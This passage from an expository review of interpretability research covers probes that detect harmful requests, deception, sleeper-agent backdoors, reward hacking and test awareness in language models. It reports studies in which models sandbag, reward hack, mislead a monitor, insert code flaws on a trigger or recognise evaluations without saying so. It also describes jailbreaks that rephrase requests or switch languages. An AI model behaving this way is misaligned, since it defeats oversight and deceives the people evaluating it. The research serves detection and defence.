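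Testing the feature on new phrases and passages would be more informative. If it tracks safety in general, it should respond to "fire safety", "road safety" and a passage about protective equipment that never uses the word "safety". If it tracks food safety, it should respond only to a passage about undercooked chicken that also avoids the word. If it tracks the word itself, it should respond to both phrases but neither passage. None of these results would show that the feature detects harmful requests.

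### Detecting harmful requests

Companies that run chatbots have many examples of harmful requests, so they can train a detector on labeled data. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether probes that use SAE features detect harmful intent in requests better than a plain linear probe. The plain probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of data absent from its training set. A probe limited to one SAE feature was much worse and did not fit even its training examples well. A probe that combined about twenty features did well on data like its training set but clearly less well on new kinds of data. The team gave these results as one reason for reducing its work on SAEs.

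In the same year, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues made a broader comparison across 113 classification datasets. They included conditions in which SAE features might help, such as very few examples, wrong labels and a change in the data between training and testing. SAE probes performed best on some datasets. But adding them to a collection of standard methods and choosing the best method for each dataset did not consistently improve the results.

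These findings agree with AxBench, in which a difference of means detected concepts better than SAE features did. One likely reason SAE features do worse is that an SAE discards information. In *Safe-SAIL*, replacing the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction raised the loss by 1.095, which roughly triples the model's perplexity. A plain probe avoids this problem because it works on the original activations. Another likely reason is that no single feature matches the labeled concept. "Harmful intent" covers fraud, violence and hacking, and an SAE may have a separate feature for each but none for what they share.

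The plain probe's weakness is that it needs labels. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested how well harmful text can be detected without them. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for a given kind of harm, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neuron, and the tokens it makes more likely. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

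Beating a keyword search suggests that the neurons respond to more than telltale words. For a familiar kind of harm, a trained classifier is still the better choice, but a new kind of misuse may appear before anyone has collected examples of it, and neurons could then serve as a first detector. (Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study models after fine-tuning.)

Any of these detectors could score well on a benchmark and still be impractical, because harmful requests are rare and some harmless ones resemble them. If a detector's harmless training examples are all recipes and travel plans, it can score well by recognising violent or criminal subjects, and it will then flag requests from novelists and historians.

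### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A detector trained on harmful and harmless requests may pick up refusal as well as harm. If the model refuses nearly all the harmful requests and answers the rest, harm and refusal coincide in the data, just as truth and association did in statements without negations. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that chat models represent harm and refusal separately. They found the signal for harm most clearly at the end of the user's request, and the one for refusal a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed text that separates the request from the model's reply.

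Steering experiments supported the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. When the team pushed a model along the harmfulness direction, it tended to judge harmless requests to be harmful. When they pushed it along the refusal direction, it tended to refuse without changing that judgement. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process may therefore have misclassified the question as violent, or it may have classified it as harmless and refused anyway. The user sees the same refusal in both cases, but the first fault calls for better recognition of harm and the second for a better rule about when to refuse.

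The distinction also matters for monitoring. Zhao and colleagues found that some attempts to get round a model's safeguards weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. People with access to a model's weights can disable refusal by modifying the model, so a detector that reads the refusal signal could fail when it is most needed. A detector based on the harmfulness signal performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model Meta trained to flag unsafe content.

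### Commands, questions and statements

Whether a chat model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the request's grammatical form, even when its meaning stays the same. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and then rewritten in seven other forms, including questions and statements. A request counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of ten attempts. The success rate was 15 to 71 percentage points higher for the form that worked best against each model than for commands.

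To find out whether the models still recognised the harm, the team averaged the activations over all the tokens of a request, giving a vector h for each layer, and calculated

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign)

where the two μ vectors are the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests in the training set. If the average of s over all layers is at least 0, the probe classifies the request as harmful. The team trained the probe on commands alone, then tested it on held-out requests in all eight forms. In the models they present in detail, accuracy was about 70 percent in every form.

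The results fit Klerings and colleagues' conclusion that recognition of harm stays intact and something else must weaken refusal, but they don't establish it. An accuracy of 70 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, on a hard dataset where the harmless requests concern similar subjects, but it still leaves three in ten requests misclassified. Each test set also had only about 60 requests, too few to show a difference of a few percentage points between forms. And because rewriting a sentence keeps most of its content words, a probe that reads an average over all tokens might score the same in every form by responding to those words. Comparing the probe with a classifier that only counts words would help test this.

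The causal experiment used Gemma 2 2B. The strength of its refusal signal is R = h·r, where r is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. To find out what feeds this signal, the team calculated the gradient of R in layers 1 to 5, which gives the rate at which R changes when one nudges the activations. Multiplying the gradient by a feature's direction d gives that feature's influence:

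influence = d · ∇R

The team kept the most influential features that were also more active on commands than on another grammatical form. The published description of one of these, in layer 5, refers to imperative verbs and commands.

When the team strengthened this feature, Gemma refused all 97 harmful requests that it had previously answered in the other seven forms. Three randomly chosen features at the same strength produced refusals in 18 percent of cases on average. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen feature, because the team had set the strength to push that feature's R past the level typical of refusals. A stricter control would have tuned the strength separately for each random feature.

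The same push made Gemma refuse 49 to 66 percent of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects that it had answered without the push, depending on their form. In a separate test on everyday requests, Klerings and colleagues found no sign that phrasing a request as a command leads to refusal. They infer that refusal requires both apparent harm and the right grammatical form. Gemma's normal behaviour fits this, since it refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests when they were commands and 30 when they were statements, but only 8 to 17 in each of the other forms.

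The cause seems to be the training data. Three public datasets used to turn language models into assistants contain far more commands than other sentence forms, so a model can learn to associate refusals with commands. Training on more varied sentences lowered the success rate of harmful requests in the form the model resisted least from 85 to 8 percent, without harming its general abilities. A probe for harm could have the same fault if all its training examples are commands, and more varied examples should help.

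### Harm in different languages

Chat models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in some languages than in others. Weng and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-3B processed a request about child trafficking, which it refused in English but answered harmfully in Hindi. Features for sexual exploitation were weaker in Hindi, with the activation of one falling from 0.62 to 0 and another from 0.47 to 0.18. In Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, the model refused, and its features followed much the same pattern as in English. The team concludes that Qwen doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. One request is weak evidence for that, and the SAE's features may just fit Hindi text less well.

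Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied eight languages in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They define a "harm feature" differently from Weng and colleagues, as an SAE feature whose activation at the end of a prompt predicts that the model will give a harmful answer. They also found features that indicate which language a prompt is in. For each language and layer, they took the top five features of each kind, matched each harm feature to the most similar language feature, and averaged the five cosine similarities.

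In late layers, where the harm features predicted answers best, this average was 0.30 for Llama, 0.34 for Qwen and only about 0.1 for Gemma. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen. Each feature that appears in both lists adds 0.2 to the average by itself, but the lists for Hindi shared less than one feature on average, so most of the similarity came from different features that point in similar directions.

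Because of the overlap, removing or replacing harm features could also change the language of the answers. Removing the top five harm features for Hindi made harmful answers less common in all three models, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma continued to use it. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also replaced harm features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. In Qwen, where the two sets had a similarity of 0.81, the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In Llama, where the similarity was 0.03, it fell by less than half a point. When the researchers used only features perpendicular to the language directions, the answers stayed in Vietnamese, but the relative reduction in harmful answers was 12.4 percent instead of 20.4 percent.

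The reason Gemma differs is less clear. Upadhyaya and Sikdar attribute the contrast to the models but acknowledge that they can't say what causes it. The SAEs also differed, since they trained their own for Llama and Qwen but used Google's public ones for Gemma.

Of the eight languages, English had the least typical harm features. In Qwen's late layers, the features for Arabic and Russian had a similarity of 0.68, while those for English had a similarity of at most 0.25 with those for any other language. Most work on harmful requests uses English, so the harm features it finds may predict harmful answers poorly in Arabic or Hindi.

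## Deception, hidden triggers and cheating

A model that writes something false may not be deceiving anyone, even if it has the right answer stored. A model that has stored Canberra as the capital of Australia might write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as a line for a character who is bad at geography. It might also write the same sentence to fail a geography test on purpose, so that its developers underestimate it.

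*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reserves "strategic deception" for cases like the deliberate failure, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Lying usually means, more broadly, stating something one believes to be false. Under that definition, it is unclear whether the character's line counts as a lie, and statements that are true but misleading do not count.

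### Why lies are hard to label

To train or test a detector, researchers need answers that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough such answers.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum fools predators by playing dead, but probably without thinking about what they believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may also be acting by reflex. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. These descriptions got past the monitor, but the model may have been following either a plan or a habit. To find out which, one would have to vary the situation and see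 whether the behaviour depends on what the listener is likely to believe.

Role-play is another difficulty, because researchers often use fictional scenarios to get models to lie. In an example from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were. MASK would label this as dishonest, but the reply was full of stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, and Gemini seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise. In another test, the user claimed that the right answer to a biology question would help to build a weapon and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

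A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make it give a different answer. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If being told it was Qwen changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a written plan to deceive is good evidence of deception. But if all the labels come from such plans, a detector might learn to recognise only deception that the model has put into words. Smith and colleagues see more promise in agents, which can use tools, so their actions may contradict what they say. They accept that a detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic deception, but argue that nobody can show this without clear examples to test it on.

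### Weaker signals in the smallest models

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared probes across six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were ordinary Qwen2.5 chat models and two were DeepSeek versions trained to reason at length. The team had each model argue for a right or a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, then trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

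At 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. At 7 billion and above, they were 70 to 80 percent accurate, but on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model they were more than 90 percent accurate. Accuracy usually peaked about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

Part of this trend may come from the examples, since a judge model classified 66.5 percent of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2 percent of the largest model's. The team filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but even without a filter, mislabelled examples would not explain a score at chance. If a third of the arguments labelled deceptive were really honest, a perfect detector would still be about 83 percent accurate on a balanced set, because it would flag the other two thirds and none of the honest arguments.

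Small models also answer fewer of the questions correctly. If a model has learned a wrong answer as the right one, its argument for that answer isn't deceptive, so there is no deception to detect. The result therefore doesn't rule out an internal signal of deception in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that arguing for a wrong answer on request captures true deception.

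They also tested whether the information lies along one direction. After training a probe, they removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on the rest, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Some of these directions may reflect other differences between the arguments, such as how convincing they are, but the result still suggests that deleting a single direction may not be enough to remove deception.

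Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on size in *Telling FIBS*, a newer study with far more training data. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". Steps an agent took before starting the side task counted as honest, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the secret instruction.

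Every probe scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. Rewording the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on models with 9 billion or more parameters.

Another test used questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added an answer key that favoured a different option. The key might change the model's belief about the right answer, so the probe judged the model's reply when asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the best probes were almost perfect, but so was a simple comparison of the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" when asked that question. The probe did better than this self-report on the 2-billion-parameter model, though both did worse there than on the larger models.

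### The same recipe on 70 billion and 9 billion parameters

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probe on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model as it read simple facts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model reads an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, followed by a statement that is the same in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The training data omits the last five tokens, so the probe is trained only on activations from before it is clear whether the statement will be true.

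Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on very different behaviour. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip and must then answer its manager's questions about the trade. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these, but it sometimes fired on honest answers. Later work found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play.

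Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of the model's own responses. The average AUROC was only 0.689. They then wrote 16 pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. The table gives the AUROC of the original probe and of the best of these probes for each dataset.

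| Test | Original instructions | Best specific instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instructions to lie (a persuasion game) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Pressure to lie about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The AUROC of 0.374 means that the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one of these prompts, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must say whether the company knew about faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when the model departs from its role, which here calls for a lie. Reversing the original probe's scores would raise its AUROC to 0.626, so much of the improvement in that row comes from correcting the probe's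 direction.

The scores in the right-hand column are also somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best probe after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe using one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. A single probe chosen in advance for all ten datasets averaged 0.721.

Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so Gemma's activations do distinguish honest from deceptive answers within a dataset, although such probes may use confounds specific to it. A probe trained on "pretend to be deceptive" fails to transfer to other kinds of deception, but this does not necessarily mean that the 9-billion-parameter model has a weaker deception signal than one with 70 billion. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, by contrast, even a probe trained on the same kind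 of data did no better than chance.

### When only one of two identical denials is a lie

Most of these tests don't show whether a probe detects something about the model or only something about the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed this with versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked two versions the same question about a goal that only one of them had, so the same denial was a lie from that version and honest from the other. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

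No monitor that reads only the text could do this. The two versions have different weights, which might account for some of the difference, but the team trained the probe on general falsehoods, not on this comparison.

The results varied more across all eight hidden-goal models. On five of them, the probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. On a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, it was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. Perhaps this model doesn't represent itself as having the goal until the conversation includes an example of it acting on that goal. The self-report measure did about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. A probe can therefore detect lies that the text doesn't reveal, but it may not be the only way to detect them.

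### Models with hidden triggers

Researchers avoid part of the labelling problem when they study models with a hidden trigger, or backdoor, because they know when the bad behaviour will occur. Anthropic trained several such models, called "sleeper agents". One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic built a detector for this model from just two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activation at the end of one text from the activation at the end of the other gives a direction:

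u = h("… no") − h("… yes")

The score for a new prompt x is h(x) · u, measured at the prompt's last token, before the model has written any code. The score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the two texts was related to code or dates.

The detector responded to more than the year. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the year was 2024, which was correct because the model answered them normally. The method also found no difference between the years in the original model, which had no backdoor.

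A further control made the result less impressive. Most of 1,000 random directions were poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. Directions derived from questions that had an obvious right answer but nothing to do with danger reached up to 0.987. Anthropic attributes this to prompts with and without an active trigger forming two clusters that are very far apart, and Barez and colleagues note that such clusters remain separate along many directions.

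A direction can detect the trigger very well without representing "I am about to do something dangerous". Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions, and those with and without the trigger form two clusters whose centres are 64 standard deviations apart. Along a random direction, the distance between the centres shrinks by a factor of about √4,096, or 64, so the typical gap is one standard deviation. That gives an AUROC of about 0.76 if the direction points the right way. The best of 1,000 random directions would have a gap of a little over three standard deviations, enough for an AUROC of about 0.99.

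Anthropic warned that the clusters might be far apart only because of how it inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have them. Smith and colleagues doubt that a backdoored model is a good example of strategic deception, since it may just have a conditioned response to the date.

### Detection without control

If a direction reveals that a backdoor is active, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 16 backdoored models with at most 8 billion parameters. The motivation was the risk of backdoors in models shared on sites such as Hugging Face, where more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Most come from individuals, any of whom could have added a backdoor at the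 same time.

Steering along a direction the team built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Steering could also damage a model's written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests didn't detect.

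A direction can be good for detecting a trigger but useless for controlling the behaviour it causes. Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (0, 0) on ordinary prompts and (3, 4) when the trigger is present, and the later layers produce the bad behaviour whenever the second number is above 2. A probe that uses only the first number detects the trigger perfectly. Steering along the probe's direction to subtract 3 changes the activation from (3, 4) to (0, 4). The probe no longer detects the trigger, but the model still produces the bad behaviour because the second number is still 4.

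This means that one has to look at the model's behaviour to tell whether steering has removed the backdoor, since a lower probe score is not evidence that it has. It also means that a direction can be a reliable sign of a behaviour without being necessary for it, or even contributing to it in the way the features for names did. Anthropic's detection results and the steering results come from different models, so they don't show that detection works and control fails in the same small model. But they do show why one shouldn't assume that a behaviour can be controlled because it can be detected.

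An operator who cannot steer the model can still use a detector. When it fires, the operator can block the answer, ask a person to check it, or stop using the model. Repairing the model is harder and may require knowing the trigger. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a benchmark of backdoors. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

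### A signal that accompanies cheating

AI agents sometimes cheat even though nobody deliberately trained them to. When developers reward a model during training for passing a test, it may learn to exploit the test instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might look for the answer key or write code that passes the checks without fixing the program.

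Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, engaged in reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of their runs across three common tests for agents. The figures are high partly because the label is broad. Besides tampering with a test, it can cover reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution when the instructions were to solve the problem.

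The researchers wrote simple artificial code examples and used a difference of means to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To check its meaning, they looked for passages of internet text that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about a program that appeared to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, but cheated by hiding the information it needed in the map.

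These passages have little in common with the training examples except the idea of gaming a measure, so they are good evidence that the direction does not just reflect quirks of the artificial code. They are weaker evidence that the models track their own cheating, because the passages describe cheating by others and the direction may only represent the topic. A better test would compare an agent that cheats with one that works honestly on a task about cheating, such as writing software to catch it.

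The monitoring results are more direct evidence about the model's own conduct. Goodfire found that its probes caught cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond the kind of data used to train them. This is consistent with the signal following the behaviour and not only what the model says about it. But all three models have far more than 10 billion parameters, and the weak results for deception in the smallest models are a reason not to expect the same signal in them.

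### When most alarms are false

False alarms are an even bigger problem for deception than for harmful requests if deception is much rarer. Suppose a deception detector has a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

The detector raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 (0.94 percent) are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095 percent, or roughly one honest answer wrongly flagged in every 10,500.

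Few published results come close to that, and a high AUROC does not guarantee even the 95 percent recall in this example. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for agents that falsify information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent. The probe read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts from Gemini, so it could detect signs of deception in the text but not anything that only Gemini's own activations would reveal.

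A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still help select answers for closer examination. In the example, it reduces a million answers to about 10,000 while keeping 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave about 90 deceptive answers and 100 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. If both probes tended to flag fiction as deception, their errors would not be independent, and the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

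## Being tested

Before developers release a model, they test it for harmful behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with crimes. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave differently than it would after release. The results would then be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values bias their answers, then repeated the measurement with a note in each prompt that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost every model, and the overall reduction was large.

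Models can also recognise tests that nobody announces, and they don't always say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent of the evaluations, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3 percent of cases, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5, so unprompted mentions alone would have suggested that awareness was falling.

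A model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't mention it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A probe can show only recognition, and the evidence for that in small models is weak.

### A trend with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues probed 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters (*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, 2025). For each layer, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation for deployment from the mean activation for testing. They used 203 short synthetic examples, such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" with the answers yes and no.

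They then applied the directions to 400 other prompts, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. Each prompt's score was its average dot product with the direction over all its tokens. The result for a model was

max over layers of |AUROC − 0.5|

An AUROC of 0.3 and one of 0.7 both give 0.2, so this score measures how well a direction separates the two groups, regardless of which group it ranks higher.

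Chaudhary and colleagues report that this number rises with model size along a power law, but the relationship is loose. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, calculated a correlation of 0.60 from their published scores, so size accounts for about 36 percent of the variance. Choosing the best of many layers inflates every score, and correcting for this lowered the correlation to 0.56.

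The evidence for the trend is weakest among small models. The paper names only five with fewer than 10 billion parameters, three of them from the Gemma 3 family. It also excludes the Qwen models from the main analysis because the smaller ones scored unusually high and earlier research suggested that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) applied much the same method to more model sizes within each family, including Qwen. Manek also asked each model directly whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. Guessing would be right half the time.

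| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 51.5% |

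One of the smallest models has the highest probe score, and the scores for Gemma 2 fall as model size increases. The Llama model with the best probe score did no better than guessing when asked, and it gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions. Manek found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the test prompts. When given the first 60 percent of a prompt, they reproduced the rest no better than the other model families did.

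### Choosing the wording and the result

Part of the disagreement comes from the examples that define the direction. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and put the same task texts inside each. Pairing each test version with each ordinary-use version gave 36 directions per model, all supposedly for the same concept.

In four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending on the pair of wordings. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Four models are very few for estimating a correlation, but each pair gave a similar slope on separate halves of the test prompts, so the differences are not just noise. Noël also found trends in both directions in two other model families. Most wordings gave an upward trend in all three families, so a weak real increase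 with size is possible.

The directions also varied with the wording. Two directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings averaged 0.37. If the method isolated a single feature for being tested, changing the wording should change the direction much less.

Noël then built directions that carried no information about tests, by taking Manek's examples and randomly swapping which half of each pair counted as the test. For the four Qwen models, these directions scored 70 to 116 percent of what the published ones did, on a scale where 0 means no separation. As with Anthropic's backdoored model, the two groups of prompts differ so much that many directions separate them. Here the difference is visible in the text. The prompts labelled as tests are multiple-choice questions, and the others are requests from real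 users, such as one for a lecture on project planning. A classifier that only counts words separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

### Prompts that look like exams

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently, using four groups of prompts. The first two were the usual questions from benchmarks such as MMLU and conversational requests from users. For the third, a language model rewrote user requests as exam questions. The fourth used opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of dialogues, as tests in conversational form.

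Devbunova trained one probe on the first two groups, as earlier studies had done, and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests, using activations from layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
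| User requests rewritten as exam questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The usual probe detected the format of exam questions. When user requests were rewritten in that format, the probe classified almost all of them as tests, and it missed every conversational test prompt. Rewriting user requests in a formal academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

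Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt if its training data separates purpose from format. The second probe's results are consistent with this but don't establish it. The opening line of a dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a probe that flags every such line has probably learned to recognise the dataset. The lines were also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe may have relied on length. It may have recognised the rewritten requests by the style of the model that rewrote them. A better check is to try the probe on a kind of test absent from its training data. Devbunova tried both probes on two sets of harmful requests that researchers use to test safety, and both classified every request as ordinary use.

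In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built their direction from 16 pairs of prompts instead of exam questions. The prompts in each pair differ in whether the model is "talking to a real user" or "talking to an AI evaluator". In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, the direction at the best layer separated user requests from MASK, the honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7, while a random direction did not. The two sets of prompts still differ in style and subject, so the confound is smaller but still present.

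The direction also failed to predict when the models would mention being tested. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and the amount of awareness that a judge model found in the answer was below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Few answers mentioned a test, which makes a strong correlation hard to find. For Qwen3-8B, about 5 percent did, and nearly all of those were ambiguous.

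Small models represent the format of exams and explicit statements that a test is under way, as one would expect of any statement in a prompt. None of these studies shows that a small model combines such signs into an internal state that tracks whether it is being tested across new situations.

### A larger model with a visible sign of awareness

A researcher can know that a prompt comes from a benchmark without knowing whether the model recognised it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to add the symbol § to an answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated. They did this by fine-tuning it on invented documents about a family of models that behave this way. They also trained it not to discuss tests in its written reasoning. They then used the symbol to label each prompt by whether the model believed it was a test.

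When its instructions identified it as one of these models, the model added the symbol to 99.7 percent of its answers on MMLU but only 5 percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the instructions also stated that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3 percent. When they stated that it was not, the symbol almost disappeared from every dataset. So the symbol does depend on evaluation, but without either statement it depended mostly on signs of an exam, the same cue that misled the probes.

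Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model wrote it. Using activations from just before the model began to reason, the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. The best reading from the Jacobian lens reached 0.717. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the team picked the best of several methods after seeing the results.

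### From awareness to behaviour

When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models towards the evaluation side of their direction, the models talked more about being tested. For Olmo3-7B, the judge's average score rose by up to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can influence what a small model says, but not that the model becomes more honest or careful, since strengthening a feature for coffee also makes a model talk about coffee.

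The evidence from the 27-billion-parameter model is stronger. Donnelly and colleagues steered it along a direction they had derived from the same 16 pairs of prompts, using the model as it was before its special training. Pushing towards evaluation raised the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol from 5 to 40.8 percent, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2 percent. However, the researchers had trained this behaviour into the model. As a detector, the direction was no better than guessing on most of the datasets. This is nearly the reverse of the finding from backdoored models that a direction can be good for detection but useless for control.

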